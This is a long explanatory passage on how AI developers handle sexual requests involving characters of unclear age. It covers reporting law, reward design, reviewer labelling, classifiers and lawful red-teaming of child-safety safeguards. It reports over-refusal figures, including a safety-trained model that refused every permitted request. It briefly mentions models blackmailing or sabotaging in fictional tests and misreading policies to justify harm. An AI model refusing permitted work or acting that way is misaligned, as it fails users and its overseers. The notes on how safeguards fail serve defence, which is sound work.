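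Some evidence suggests that warnings work. *reThink Chatbot Evaluation* (Scanlan et al., 2024) found that searches for abuse material on Pornhub fell during a trial that showed British users who made them a warning and a chatbot that offered help. Scanlan is also one of two academics who independently evaluated a trial of deterrent messages for OpenAI's new approach. But a person who asks for a love scene about students hasn't made their purpose as clear as someone who searches for abuse material, and a warning about child abuse would only confuse or insult them.

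The 24-hour pause is a mild penalty for someone who was looking for CSAM, but it would be a harsh one for a writer on deadline whose chapter was misread, and removing the conversation could also delete the draft. OpenAI aims these measures at attempts to find abusive material, and it should use them only for that. If the only problem is an unclear age, the assistant should decline or write the characters as adults, and the user should keep the rest of the conversation.

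### When a company has to report

Section 2258A of the US federal criminal code requires online providers that become aware of apparent CSAM on their services to report it to NCMEC as soon as reasonably possible. Since 2024, the duty has also covered child sex trafficking and the enticement of children. The law doesn't require providers to search for any of this.

The duty to report is narrower than the companies' own bans. It covers images that meet the federal definition of child pornography, which excludes prose, and the list of offences leaves out section 1466A, the law on obscene drawings. A written sex scene between fictional students therefore doesn't trigger the duty by itself, whatever their ages. It could still become evidence of a reportable crime, for example if the user says they are sending it to a child.

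Congress has given companies reasons to report when in doubt. A provider with at least 100 million monthly users can be fined up to $850,000 the first time it knowingly and wilfully fails to report, and up to $1 million after that. A separate section protects providers from most lawsuits over the reports they make. A company therefore risks far more by withholding a report than by sending a mistaken one, while the user and the police bear the burden of the mistake.

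Those drawbacks are considerable. *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with people at companies, at NCMEC and in law enforcement. It found that officers had more reports than they could investigate and often couldn't tell which ones would lead to a child in danger. NCMEC says that more than 10% of the industry's reports in 2025 lacked enough information to show where the offence had happened. For some companies, including xAI and Character Technologies, which runs the companion service Character.AI, the share was over half. NCMEC noted that xAI's reports had improved significantly by early 2026.

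More caution at this stage means sending better reports. OpenAI tells developers to include whatever helps to identify the suspect and route the case to the right police force, such as internet addresses and device identifiers. The company should also state whether the depicted person is real, invented or unknown, and whether it believes AI made the image, because an officer may otherwise spend days looking for a child who doesn't exist.

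### A wrongful report, and how to appeal

In February 2021 a father in San Francisco noticed that his toddler's genitals were swollen. A nurse asked for photographs before a video consultation, so he and his wife took some on his phone, and the doctor prescribed antibiotics. The phone copied the pictures to Google's servers, where a classifier flagged them. Google disabled his account two days after the pictures were taken. Kashmir Hill reported the case in The New York Times in August 2022, calling him only Mark to protect his reputation.

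Google also reported Mark, and the San Francisco police obtained a warrant for his searches, messages, location history, photographs and videos. The investigator concluded that no crime had occurred but couldn't reach Mark to tell him, because Mark's email address and phone number had both been with Google. Hill found a second father, in Houston, who had much the same experience after a doctor asked for pictures of his son.

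In these cases the classifier correctly recognised a naked child and nobody misjudged an age, but people drew the wrong conclusion about the photographs. Human review didn't prevent the error. Google said its reviewers had seen no rash or redness in Mark's pictures, but they didn't have the nurse's message that explained them. A reviewer might similarly see one flagged scene without the chapter that establishes the characters' ages.

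Mark appealed through a form and explained the infection. Google turned him down within days. After the police cleared him, he appealed again with their report, and Google still refused to restore the account. It told Hill it stood by its decision and pointed to a video on Mark's phone of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. Mark didn't remember the video but thought it sounded like a private family moment. The police had seen everything in the account and found no crime. An appeal has little value if the company won't reconsider when someone with far more information reaches the opposite conclusion.

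OpenAI's terms of use let people challenge a suspension or a closed account by contacting support. The EU's Digital Services Act gives users of online platforms stronger rights. They have at least six months to complain about a decision, the platform can't settle the complaint by automated means alone, and they can then take the dispute to an independent body. Very small companies are exempt. The Act defines an online platform as a service that spreads users' content to the public, which covers Grok's replies on X but may not cover a private conversation with an assistant.

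A good appeal goes to a new reviewer, who reads the whole conversation and any chapters the user wants to add. The company should tell the user which rule it thinks they broke so that they can respond, even if it keeps its detection method secret. It should keep the removed conversation until the appeal is over, under strict access controls and within the law, because the conversation may contain the passage that clears the user. Users should be able to retrieve unrelated files while they wait. Mark lost more than a decade of contacts, emails and family photographs along with the flagged ones.

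If the appeal succeeds, the company should restore the account and remove the violation from the user's record, so that it doesn't count towards a longer suspension later. If the company has already reported the user to NCMEC, it should send a correction as promptly as it sent the report. It should also add the case to the examples it uses to check its screens, because a successful appeal is one of the few ways a company learns about a false positive that its reviewers confirmed.

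## Training the behaviour into a model

By controlling what the model learns from and then training it to apply the written rule, a developer can prevent many of the mistakes that human reviewers and appeals would otherwise have to correct.

### Why removing abuse material isn't enough

Developers of image models collect billions of pictures from the web, and some of those pictures may be CSAM. The best-known case is LAION-5B, a public dataset of 5.8 billion captioned image links. LAION, the nonprofit that compiled it, filtered it before release, but *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reported many hundreds of known abuse images in it, along with new ones that outside organisations then verified.

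LAION withdrew the dataset in December 2023 and released a cleaned version eight months later. LAION (2024) says it compared its links with about 16 million hashes, the digital fingerprints of known or suspected abuse material, from the IWF and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection. Using these hashes and a further list from Thiel, it found and removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 in his report, without anyone at LAION having to open a suspect link. LAION concluded that filters alone weren't reliable enough and advised other developers to use hash lists as well. The cleaned dataset may still contain CSAM that nobody has catalogued.

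Cleaning the dataset didn't change the models already trained on it. Thiel wanted distributors to withdraw those models, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. In August 2024 the company Runway ML took down an old version of the image generator Stable Diffusion, which the Stanford researchers had called the most popular model for generating explicit imagery.

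An image model trained on a dataset with no CSAM may still combine adult sexual content with innocent pictures of children, much as a model that has seen astronauts and horses can draw an astronaut on a horse. Thorn's Safety by Design principles therefore call for developers to keep the two kinds of material apart. Thorn expects this to make deliberate misuse harder and to reduce the chance that an innocuous request produces abusive material. The second benefit matters when a character's age is unclear, since an image model may give a child's face to a figure whose age the user never mentioned.

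Thorn (2024) names nine companies that committed to the principles at the start, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Stability AI's *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse* lists separation among its specific promises. A year and a half later, Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025) found that more companies needed a way to deal with recombination in every medium. It also warned that general filters for adult content may miss signs specific to CSAM. Anthropic was relying partly on such a filter at the time. Its *Progress on our Child Safety Commitments* (2025) says the company had begun running one over images from the web while still setting up hash matching for its training data. The risk is smaller for Claude than for an image generator because Claude produces only text.

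Separation has proved hard to do well. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tried to remove all images of children from the training data of image models. They tested more than 20 automated ways of finding children in captioned pictures, and the best found 94%. If 5% of a billion images showed children, that method would miss three million of them.

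Creţu and colleagues then trained models on filtered data and measured how easily the models could combine two concepts. For legal and ethical reasons, they used a harmless stand-in, a child wearing glasses. Producing the combination took only a few more attempts with filtering. The children in the pictures also looked at least six years older than those from unfiltered models. The researchers conclude that current filters offer limited protection when a company keeps the model on its own servers, and none when it releases the model for download.

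That is a poor result against a determined abuser, who can keep trying. It is better for accidents, because an innocent user usually makes one request, and a filter that makes an unwanted result five times rarer prevents four-fifths of them. But the filtered models were also worse at drawing playgrounds, and less likely to draw a young woman when asked for a woman or a mother. The filters may have removed some adults who looked young, the same mistake age-estimation software makes with real people.

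Developers can't separate text in this way without removing children from most of literature. A language model also needs training text about 15-year-olds' lives to recognise a 15-year-old in a story. But recombination happens in text too. When OpenAI's engineers used sexual material to prepare ChatGPT's adult mode, the models also produced illegal scenarios. Most of the protection for prose therefore has to come from training the model in how to respond.

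### From a written rule to trained behaviour

A language model first learns to predict text from a large set of documents. At that stage it will continue almost any story, and a written rule about ages has no effect. Developers usually begin to change this with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on requests paired with good replies. For the rule on unclear ages, one pair might be a request for a love scene between two people of unstated age and a reply that makes both recognisably adult.

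Examples can't cover every request, so developers also use reinforcement learning. The model writes several replies, a scoring system rates them, and training makes highly rated replies more likely. In the standard version, people compare replies and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their preferences. The results depend heavily on the instructions those people receive. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes OpenAI annotators who favoured replies with an American suicide hotline number, useless to people elsewhere. The researchers' first model trained on human safety ratings refused every permitted request in the evaluation set. The ratings had included too few examples of low scores for refusing a permitted request.

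Mu and colleagues replaced the overall ratings with many small questions. A grading model estimates the probability that each of a list of statements is true of a reply, such as that it refuses or that it judges the user. The total reward is

R = R₀ + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ

where R₀ is an ordinary helpfulness score, each φ is mostly one of those probabilities, and each weight w sets how much it counts. A developer could add statements about age, for example that the reply sexualises someone whose age is still unclear. Changing the rule then means changing a statement, which is far cheaper than collecting thousands of new ratings. The grader has to be good, however. The largest one judged the statements correctly 94% of the time, and the smallest 44%.

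Human evaluators compared three versions of the resulting model on requests that included erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm.

| Training | Replies free of prohibited content | Permitted requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| **Helpfulness only** | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| **With human safety ratings** | 100% | 84.7% |
| **With rule-based rewards** | 97.3% | 97.0% |

Mu and colleagues prefer the rule-based version because it scores best on a measure that weights both errors equally, which is a questionable choice for child safety. On this set of requests, rule-based rewards avoided about 35 wrong refusals but let through nine or ten replies with prohibited content. That exchange is worthwhile only if a prohibited reply is less than about four times as bad as a wrong refusal, and few people would accept that ratio for sexual content about minors. A developer could get a stricter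 result from the same method by increasing the weight on the relevant statements.

### Training a model to reason about the rule

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, so a developer can train it to consult the rule in those steps. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's method, called deliberative alignment. To produce training examples, the developer adds the relevant policy to a request, tells a model to consult it, and records the reasoning and the answer. A judging model discards unsafe answers. The developer then removes the policy from the remaining examples and trains a new model on them, so that the model learns to recall and apply the policy without seeing it.

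This suits cases where a character's age is unclear, because the model has to weigh several cues before it decides. But written reasoning doesn't guarantee that the model weighed them. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, warn that the reasoning can be a "rubber stamp" for an answer the model was going to give anyway. *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (2026) found signs that making a model reason over an outside policy can leave it too conservative.

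Kim and Kumar found that letting a model explore harmful reasoning before it returns to a safe answer reduced over-refusal. A developer shouldn't copy that method directly here, because the model might write sexual content about a minor in its reasoning. The developer could safely use a narrower version, in which the model sets out the arguments that the character is an adult and that the character is a minor, and writes no part of the scene until it has decided between them.

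Yuan and colleagues added a further change that OpenAI used in GPT-5. Earlier training taught models either to comply or to refuse. The newer method, safe-completion, allows a full answer, a partial answer that stays within the policy, or a refusal that offers an alternative. The reward for a reply is

r = h × s

where h is its helpfulness and s its safety, each between 0 and 1. A severe or definite violation has a safety score of 0 and so earns nothing, however helpful it is. Borderline violations get a score in between.

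Those in-between scores could lead training to favour a scene that sexualises a minor over a refusal. Suppose graders gave a toned-down scene about a 16-year-old 0.5 for safety, because nothing explicit happened, and 0.9 for helpfulness. Its reward would be 0.45, while a polite refusal with a weak alternative might score 1 for safety and 0.3 for helpfulness, for a reward of 0.3. A developer can prevent this by giving a safety score of 0 to anything that sexualises a minor, however mildly. The formula then works well for characters whose ages the user left open, since a love scene between clearly adult characters can score highly on both measures and earn a much higher reward than a refusal.

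OpenAI tested safe-completion on about 9,000 safety-related requests from ChatGPT users, including some for erotic content. GPT-5 was safer in every category than o3, an earlier model trained to refuse, but the models also differed in many other ways. In a better-controlled comparison, people rated 90% of safe-completion replies as safe, compared with 87% of replies from a model trained to refuse. They found the safe-completion reply more helpful in 53% of pairs and the refusal-trained model's reply more helpful in 30%. These human ratings covered only requests about illicit behaviour, and no published result covers sexual content about minors separately.

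More recent research keeps the refusal but improves its wording. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) found that models refused fewer harmless requests if the refusals in their training data gave a reason without a stock sentence such as "I can't help with that". *ALTSTEER* (2026) adjusts a model's internal activity as it replies, and aims to make refusals more constructive without changing the limit on what the model will do. Both fit the earlier advice to state the principle and offer other help.

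Safer models still tend to refuse more harmless requests. *Blind Refusal* (2026) cites a correlation of 0.89 between safety scores and rates of over-refusal across 32 leading models. OpenAI's tests suggest that a better method can improve both, so the trade-off isn't inevitable. But a developer who reports only a drop in harmful replies leaves out whether the model also refuses more harmless requests.

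### Teaching the reasons as well as the rule

Anthropic has evidence that models learn more from examples that include the reasons for the assistant's choice. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied a different problem, in which models in fictional tests committed blackmail or sabotage to reach their goals. Training on thousands of examples of an assistant behaving well in similar situations reduced the rate of this misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the replies also discussed the values behind the choice, the rate fell to about 3%.

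In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about their behaviour specification before showing them any examples. They compared specifications that had the same five rules. When the specification contained only these rules, one model misread its own policies to justify a harmful action in 20% of cases. Adding more detailed rules reduced this to 12%, and adding the reasons for each rule reduced it to 2%.

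There is a real danger that a model will misread a policy on ages as permitting what it forbids. A model that has learned only that "a stated adult age is evidence of adulthood" may accept the number 22 for a character who is a child in every other respect. If it has also learned that readers respond to the whole portrayal, it has a reason to reject the number. The two studies didn't test child safety or creative writing, so we can't use their figures to predict how much this would help. They are still good grounds for including the reasons in the training data, which takes little extra work.

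### A training set for unclear ages

The most useful training examples for this problem come in matched groups. The requests in each group differ only in one detail relevant to the character's age, so the model can't get the answers right by reacting to topic, style or length.

| What changes within the group | What stays the same | What the model should learn |
|---|---|---|
| **The stated age** | The plot and setting | An age under 18 settles the matter |
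| **How the story portrays the character** | A stated adult age | A number doesn't outweigh a childlike portrayal |
| **Whom a cue describes** | The cue itself, such as a school | A cue counts only if it bears on a depicted person's age |
| **Whether the request is sexual** | The young characters | Stories about teenagers are usually harmless |
| **When a cue appears** | The facts of the story | An early detail still counts many messages later |

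The training set also needs many clear-cut cases, such as love scenes between pensioners and history essays about schools. Without them, a model may learn to refuse whenever a particular word appears. Suppose 1,000 training requests mention a school and 900 of them should be refused. A model that refuses all of them will be right 90% of the time, so training does little to teach it to use the rest of the request. If only half should be refused, the word alone doesn't predict the right reply, and the model has to use the rest of the request.

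In a balanced training set, half the requests involve minors. If only 1% of real requests do, the model may start by assuming that a character is as likely to be a minor as an adult when evidence of age is weak. The developer should therefore test the trained model on a realistic mix of requests and adjust it if it refuses too often.

Reinforcement learning usually needs bad replies as well as good ones. For requests that should be refused, Mu and colleagues had a model generate a reply with the prohibited content, then trained the reward to rank it last. Nobody should do this for sexual content about minors, which companies ban and which may be illegal in Canada and Australia even in writing alone. The bad reply can instead be one line agreeing to write the scene, without the scene itself. Other bad replies, such as an unnecessary refusal or an accusation against the user, are safe to write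 in full.

Developers should hold back some of the groups to check what the model has learned. They have to hold back whole groups, because a model trained on one version of a request has seen most of what is in the others. The held-back groups should also differ in kind from the rest. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on situations close to a test improved the test result but not the model's behaviour on their wider checks.

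### When reviewers disagree

Trained reviewers have to decide the right reply for each request, and they will often disagree when a character's age is unclear. In its safe-completion study, OpenAI had three to five people assess each pair of replies, and that number is reasonable here too. Each reviewer should record a judgement of the character's age, and the evidence for it, before seeing the other reviewers' judgements.

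Some disagreements between reviewers come from unclear instructions. If two reviewers differ over whether a 17-year-old university student counts as a minor, the developer should clarify the instructions and have the affected cases labelled again. Other disagreements remain after everyone has understood the rule, because the story supports both readings. A majority vote would hide this ambiguity. If three of five reviewers see an adult, labelling the case "adult" would train the model to be confident about an age that careful readers disagree on.

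A disputed case is better labelled "unclear", with the rule's default for unclear ages as the right reply. The training set is meant to teach the model how to handle these cases, though developers may want to discard them because they make the data look unreliable.

Reviewers can also agree on the wrong label. They may all mistake a disabled adult who lives with her parents for a child, or judge a story about two young men more strictly than one about a man and a woman. Developers can easily detect these biases before training by comparing labels within matched groups. If changing only the character's disability or the sex of one partner changes the label, the reviewers are biased.

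### Protecting the reviewers

People who label this material may read a lot of distressing text. According to the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic's contracts with the companies that supply its crowd workers set out wellness standards that those companies must follow. Good standards would let people decline the subject without losing other work, limit the hours they spend on it, and pay for counselling.

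Good task design can protect reviewers more than counselling can. Reviewers need details about a character to judge its age, but they seldom need the sexual part of a request, so a developer can replace that part with a short neutral description. Hash matching means people don't have to look at known abuse images. Automated graders reduce the volume further. Mu and colleagues, for example, needed people to label only 518 replies to tune theirs. But a grader that handles the easy cases leaves people with mostly hard ones, so the developer should mix in ordinary material. This also improves accuracy, because people's guesses about age drift towards the ages they have just seen.

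### Correcting a model with its system prompt

Training takes time, and developers often find a weakness shortly before a release. They can then add an instruction to the system prompt, as Anthropic did in June 2026 for the child-safety weaknesses it had found in Fable 5. Anthropic reported that the prompt updates had largely dealt with these weaknesses, and that it was working on them in training for future models.

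The weaknesses it described did not involve characters of unclear age. In one test, a user asked for the warning signs of grooming, and the model gave more specific examples of what groomers write than a parent would need. It had identified the risk of misuse, but it added caveats without changing the substance. In a few other cases, the summary of the model's reasoning contained sensitive text that the final answer had correctly withheld. This second problem matters for anyone training a model to reason at length about ages, because users may be able to read the reasoning.

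The prompt seems to have helped. Without it, Fable 5 responded appropriately throughout 88% of long test conversations about child safety, compared with 96% with it, though the margins of error nearly overlap. A developer can also change a prompt within hours, and undo the change just as quickly if it makes the model refuse acceptable requests.

But a system prompt affects only the product that uses it, and Anthropic can only encourage outside developers to write something comparable. Prompting is also less effective for some behaviour. Anthropic found this when it tried to stop the same model from agreeing that self-harm is an effective way to cope, and said it would consider a fix in training. A prompt is a sensible temporary measure when a model misjudges an age cue, but the correction should be trained into the model if the mistake keeps recurring or outside developers are likely to encounter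 it.

### Classifiers that read a written policy

A developer can also put the rule into a separate classifier. A traditional classifier learns its categories from thousands of labelled examples, so changing the rule requires new labels and more training. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard instead takes a policy along with each message and reasons about whether the message breaks it. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*, developers can change the policy at any time and read the reasoning behind each decision. If a team found that its policy didn't cover flashbacks, it could add a sentence about them and use the new version the same day.

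In March 2026, OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* introduced six ready-made policies for this model, two of which cover graphic sexual content and romantic or violent roleplay. They are meant to protect teenage users, so they don't determine a character's age, and a service for adults that adopted them unchanged would block graphic scenes about 50-year-olds. OpenAI calls the policies a starting point and encourages developers to adapt them.

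A developer could write a similar policy for depicted people, using the rule proposed earlier. The developer would have to specify how to weigh the cues and what to do when they conflict because, as OpenAI notes, safety classifiers depend on clear definitions. The classifier would also need the earlier conversation as input. Reasoning about every message takes more computing power than producing a simple score, so a service might use a faster classifier to find sexual content and send only that content to the reasoning classifier.

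An assistant and a classifier that share one policy will both miss whatever the policy leaves out. Having different people write the worked examples for each would reduce the overlap in what they miss.

### Models that anyone can download

Most of these protections depend on the developer running the model. Some companies instead release a model's weights, the numbers set during training, for anyone to download. Whoever downloads them decides whether to use a system prompt or a classifier, and can train the model further. The developer can't suspend an account or see how anyone uses the model, and a correction reaches only the people who choose to install it. When Runway took down its old version of Stable Diffusion, it couldn't remove the copies people already had.

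Further training can also undo what the developer taught. Creţu and colleagues found that it removed the small protection filtering had given, and that it could restore a missing concept even if the filter had been perfect. A trained refusal is probably at least as easy to undo, because the model still has the underlying knowledge.

Thorn argues that companies should give open models the same safeguards as closed ones, including clean training data, a way for users to report problems and documented testing for misuse. These safeguards help the many people who use a model unmodified, such as a small company building a storytelling app, but they won't stop someone who sets out to remove them. The developer's strongest control is therefore deciding what to release. Once released, an image model can't be recalled, so if it has learned both adult sexual content and what children look like, and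 the developer can't separate the two, the developer should keep the weights private.

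## Testing the behaviour within the law

A developer can't test an image generator's child-safety measures by trying to defeat them, because a successful attempt may create an image that is illegal to make or possess. American federal law has no exception for safety testing. It gives a defence to someone who possessed fewer than three illegal images and promptly destroyed or reported them, but that defence doesn't cover making them, and a systematic test could soon produce three or more.

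Tests of unclear ages are especially risky because testers can't know beforehand whether the result will be lawful. A request for a sexual picture of a 19-year-old may produce a figure who looks 15. Written tests carry less legal risk in the United States, where the federal definition of CSAM covers only images. A company with testers in Canada or Australia also has to consider laws that cover prose.

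### The case for a safe harbour

Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, wants Congress to create a narrow safe harbour for companies that test whether their models can produce CSAM. A safe harbour protects people from liability if they keep to stated conditions. As Mithani (2025) reports in *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, Pfefferkorn argues that tens of millions of people use the big companies' models every day, and that those models might produce illegal images even for users who didn't want them. Testers are responsible for finding weaknesses before offenders do, but they have to stop short of the most informative tests, while offenders can try anything to get such images.

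The legal risk also discourages work that might be lawful. An engineer at Thorn told Mithani that the organisation would do more of its own testing if it knew which parts were legally risky. When one of Thorn's detection models performs badly, its engineers must wait for feedback from partners authorised to store and review CSAM.

Pfefferkorn repeated her proposal in a New York Times op-ed after the Grok case. According to Newser, she compared AI testers with cybersecurity researchers, who also risked prosecution for looking for weaknesses. In 2022, the Justice Department announced that it wouldn't charge cybersecurity researchers who acted in good faith, but it did so only after major Russian hacks. The department could publish a letter making a similar commitment about AI testing, or the president could issue an executive order. Either would be quicker than a law, but a later administration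 could withdraw it. The department could also make private agreements with individual companies, though Pfefferkorn doubts that this would work for a whole industry.

One objection to a legal exception for safety testing is that offenders could pose as testers. Pfefferkorn suggests protecting only a company's employees and contractors. That would make the exception harder to abuse, but it would leave out independent researchers, who may be more willing to publish embarrassing results. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposed that AI companies promise not to sue such researchers or suspend their accounts for good-faith work. Such a promise applies to a company's own terms of use and can't protect anyone from a criminal charge.

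Pfefferkorn has also met political resistance from people who see a safe harbour as a favour to big technology companies. Companies also might not use it, since it would remove an excuse for not testing but wouldn't require them to test. Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy*, a blog post about the op-ed, supports changing the law but doubts that xAI is much interested in making Grok safer.

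Authorised tests would also create new abusive images, which could leak. Creating abusive material is easier to justify when testing image models than text models, because harmless substitutes leave important questions about image models unanswered. A developer can learn most of what it needs to know about a writing assistant from whether it agrees to a request, without having it write the scene.

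Some states have made their own exceptions. Arkansas allows for adversarial testing in its law on possessing CSAM, but Mithani notes that state exceptions don't protect anyone from prosecution under stricter federal law.

No federal safe harbour for model testing appears to have become law by early December 2026. A bill that reached the House of Representatives in May, described in BillTrack50's *Safe Cloud Storage Act* (2025), would protect approved cloud companies that store abuse material for the police, but not developers that want to test a model.

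### Authorised testing in the UK

The UK has gone further than the United States, but its new defence isn't yet available to testers. The government proposed it in November 2025, when a minister told the House of Lords that testers could face prosecution for creating illegal images (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025). The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* became law on 29 April 2026. Section 111, in force since 29 June, allows the government to create a defence for people it authorises to test technology.

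The government still has to write regulations that create the defence, and both Houses of Parliament have to approve them. It doesn't appear to have made any as of early December. Until it does, a British tester who creates an illegal image can't rely on the defence.

The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) names AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as possible testers. The AI Security Institute, a government research body, expects ministers to authorise only a few organisations, according to its *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*. The government could attach conditions to each authorisation, charge fees, and suspend or withdraw permission. It could also make breaking the conditions a crime punishable by a fine. The government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum*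 explains that Parliament would approve the regulations but not each authorisation, so that the government could respond quickly to changes in the technology.

The defence could cover realistic images, drawings and some text. In a letter about the proposal, the Home Office cited advice on grooming techniques as an example of such text. Authorised organisations could also examine models that offenders have adapted to produce CSAM. Possessing these models would otherwise be illegal under the Act's new offence.

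The Act's list of relevant offences leaves out its own new offence on realistic pornography in which someone appears to be, or pretends to be, under 16. This gap matters for unclear ages because a test of how an image model depicts young-looking adults could produce such a picture. Ministers can add the offence to the list through further regulations, and they should do so before it comes into force.

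Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing* reports that testing under this scheme would be voluntary and that campaigners have called for mandatory safeguards. AISI acknowledges that testing a model before release can't fully prevent misuse afterwards, particularly if people can download the model and run it themselves.

### Designing a lawful test

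Until the law changes, developers have to learn what they can from lawful tests. The Technology Coalition, an industry group that works against online child abuse, recommends in *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (July 2026) that teams involve lawyers and child-safety specialists when deciding which risks they can test directly and which require a lawful proxy.

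Before anyone sends a request, lawyers should approve a written plan that covers the countries where the testers and servers are, what the system may produce, and when a test must stop. A plan for written requests that is lawful in California may not be lawful for a colleague in Toronto.

The testers should include people who understand how offenders behave, but testing unclear ages also takes other expertise. Someone who reads a lot of romance can tell whether a student character comes across as an adult, and someone who knows a drawing style can judge whether a character drawn in it looks like one. A team made up only of child-safety specialists may be good at finding requests the assistant wrongly accepts but overlook many that it wrongly refuses.

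Each lawful proxy answers part of what the developer wants to know.

| Question | Lawful proxy | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| **Can the assistant judge a character's age?** | Ask it about characters in passages with no sexual content | Whether it uses the same judgement when a request is sexual |
| **Would it accept a prohibited request?** | Describe the request in neutral terms and record only its decision | Whether its full reply would match that decision |
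| **Can an image check recognise apparent minors?** | Use licensed, non-sexual photographs of people whose ages are known | How accurate it is on sexual images |
| **Can an image model combine things it learned separately?** | Test a harmless combination | Whether it combines prohibited concepts as easily |

The second proxy suits the rule on unclear ages particularly well. The test ends when the assistant chooses whether to write the scene, leave out the sexual content, ask a question or decline, so nobody has to create or read a sexual scene. Reviewers can then compare the choice with the answer they agreed on beforehand.

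A model that only has to name its decision may choose differently than when it has to write the reply. A developer can measure the difference with requests that the service permits and that plainly involve adults. If the assistant says it would write 95% of these scenes but writes only 80% when asked, its stated decisions aren't a reliable guide to its behaviour. The developer can also check full replies to non-sexual requests, for example to see whether a character whose age the user left open comes across as an adult.

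WebWire's *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*, a press release from July 2026, describes a way to test a generative model for harmful capabilities without having it generate anything. This could help a company decide whether to host a downloadable model. A hosted service would still need other tests to check whether its safeguards would stop a user from making images that the model can produce.

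### Testing each layer

A developer should test each safeguard separately, then all of them together. If the team looks only at what reaches the user, a good output classifier can hide the fact that the model accepts too many prohibited requests. The problem will then show up when the classifier fails or an outside developer uses the model without it.

Testing each layer separately also shows where false positives come from. Suppose a finished product refuses 6% of permitted love scenes. If the model alone refuses 1% and the classifier blocks the rest, retraining the model will do little for users.

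OpenAI (2026) tested its November image classifier separately, on both stored images and live traffic. A company that adopts the classifier still needs to test its own product, because its users may upload different images and it may act on the scores differently.

A team testing an image system's checks separately shouldn't switch off its safeguards and send it risky requests, because that makes an illegal result more likely. It can test the request check without running the image generator. It can test the output check's judgement of age on ordinary photographs, and its detection of sexual content on lawful pictures of clearly middle-aged adults. Neither output test shows how well the check works when sexual content and apparent youth occur together, which is one of the best arguments for authorised testing.

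### When a test produces illegal material

A lawful test can still produce illegal material by accident, so the team needs a procedure for handling it before testing begins. The Technology Coalition points out that companies must report illegal material even if it came from their own testing. The tester should stop, avoid copying or sharing the output, and contact a named person who is trained to handle it. The tester should not delete the output immediately, because American providers have to preserve the contents of a report to NCMEC for a year. The company's lawyers should decide who secures the material and how.

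An ordinary report suggests a suspect and perhaps a child in danger. The coalition has created a standard template for reporting AI-generated material, which companies can use to tell NCMEC that an image came from a test and that there is no typical suspect or victim. This helps investigators prioritise urgent cases. The coalition also wants companies to count such outputs separately from those that users encountered, because otherwise a company that tests thoroughly could look more dangerous than one that doesn't test.

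Testers need the same protection as the people who label training data. The UK government plans to have experts help design safeguards for authorised testing, including support for researchers' wellbeing. Tests that stop once the model decides whether to comply already spare people most of the distressing material. If a test accidentally produces an image, the company should offer support to everyone who saw it, including an engineer who only opened a log file.

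### Published results from Anthropic

Anthropic publishes some of the most detailed child-safety results for writing assistants. Its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, describes tests using single requests in seven languages and longer conversations in which another Claude model played the user. Anthropic's policy experts wrote a description of each simulated user's character and aims. A conversation passed only if the tested model behaved appropriately throughout.

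In each cell below, the first figure is for the model without a system prompt and the second is for the model with the Claude website's prompt.

| Model | Harmful single requests handled safely | Harmless single requests refused | Long conversations handled appropriately |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sonnet 5** | 99.95% / 99.89% | 0.63% / 1.35% | 88% / 96% |
| **Sonnet 4.6** | 99.94% / 99.96% | 0.36% / 0.69% | 92% / 85% |
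| **Opus 4.8** | 100% / 100% | 0.44% / 0.38% | 89% / 96% |
| **Fable 5** | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0.12% | 88% / 96% |

The scores for harmful single requests are so close to 100% that they hardly distinguish the models. Long conversations are much harder, and without a system prompt, each of these models behaved inappropriately at some point in about one in ten. Anthropic's experts considered most of Sonnet 5's mistakes, such as advice that was too specific, less than ideal rather than actively harmful. But the model also occasionally gave information related to grooming when a harmful request looked innocent.

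Sonnet 5 did better than Sonnet 4.6 in long conversations on the website, but it refused about twice as many harmless requests there. Anthropic found this extra caution in areas such as questions about content moderation. The website's prompt didn't help every model, and it lowered Sonnet 4.6's score by seven points, so a developer has to test a new prompt on each model that will use it.

These results don't reflect all the safeguards in the finished product, so they aren't estimates of how often users receive harmful replies. Anthropic also updates its tests and warns that scores for older models may differ from those it published before.

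Anthropic noticed that Sonnet 5 with the website's prompt was sometimes more permissive when a request was fictional or creative, though it gave no figure for this, and it was considering changes to the prompt. It also tested requests with ambiguous context and reported strong performance, but it gave no separate score for characters of unclear age. A model could get 99.95% of the harmful requests right and still handle such characters badly if the test contained few of them.

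### What OpenAI and Google report

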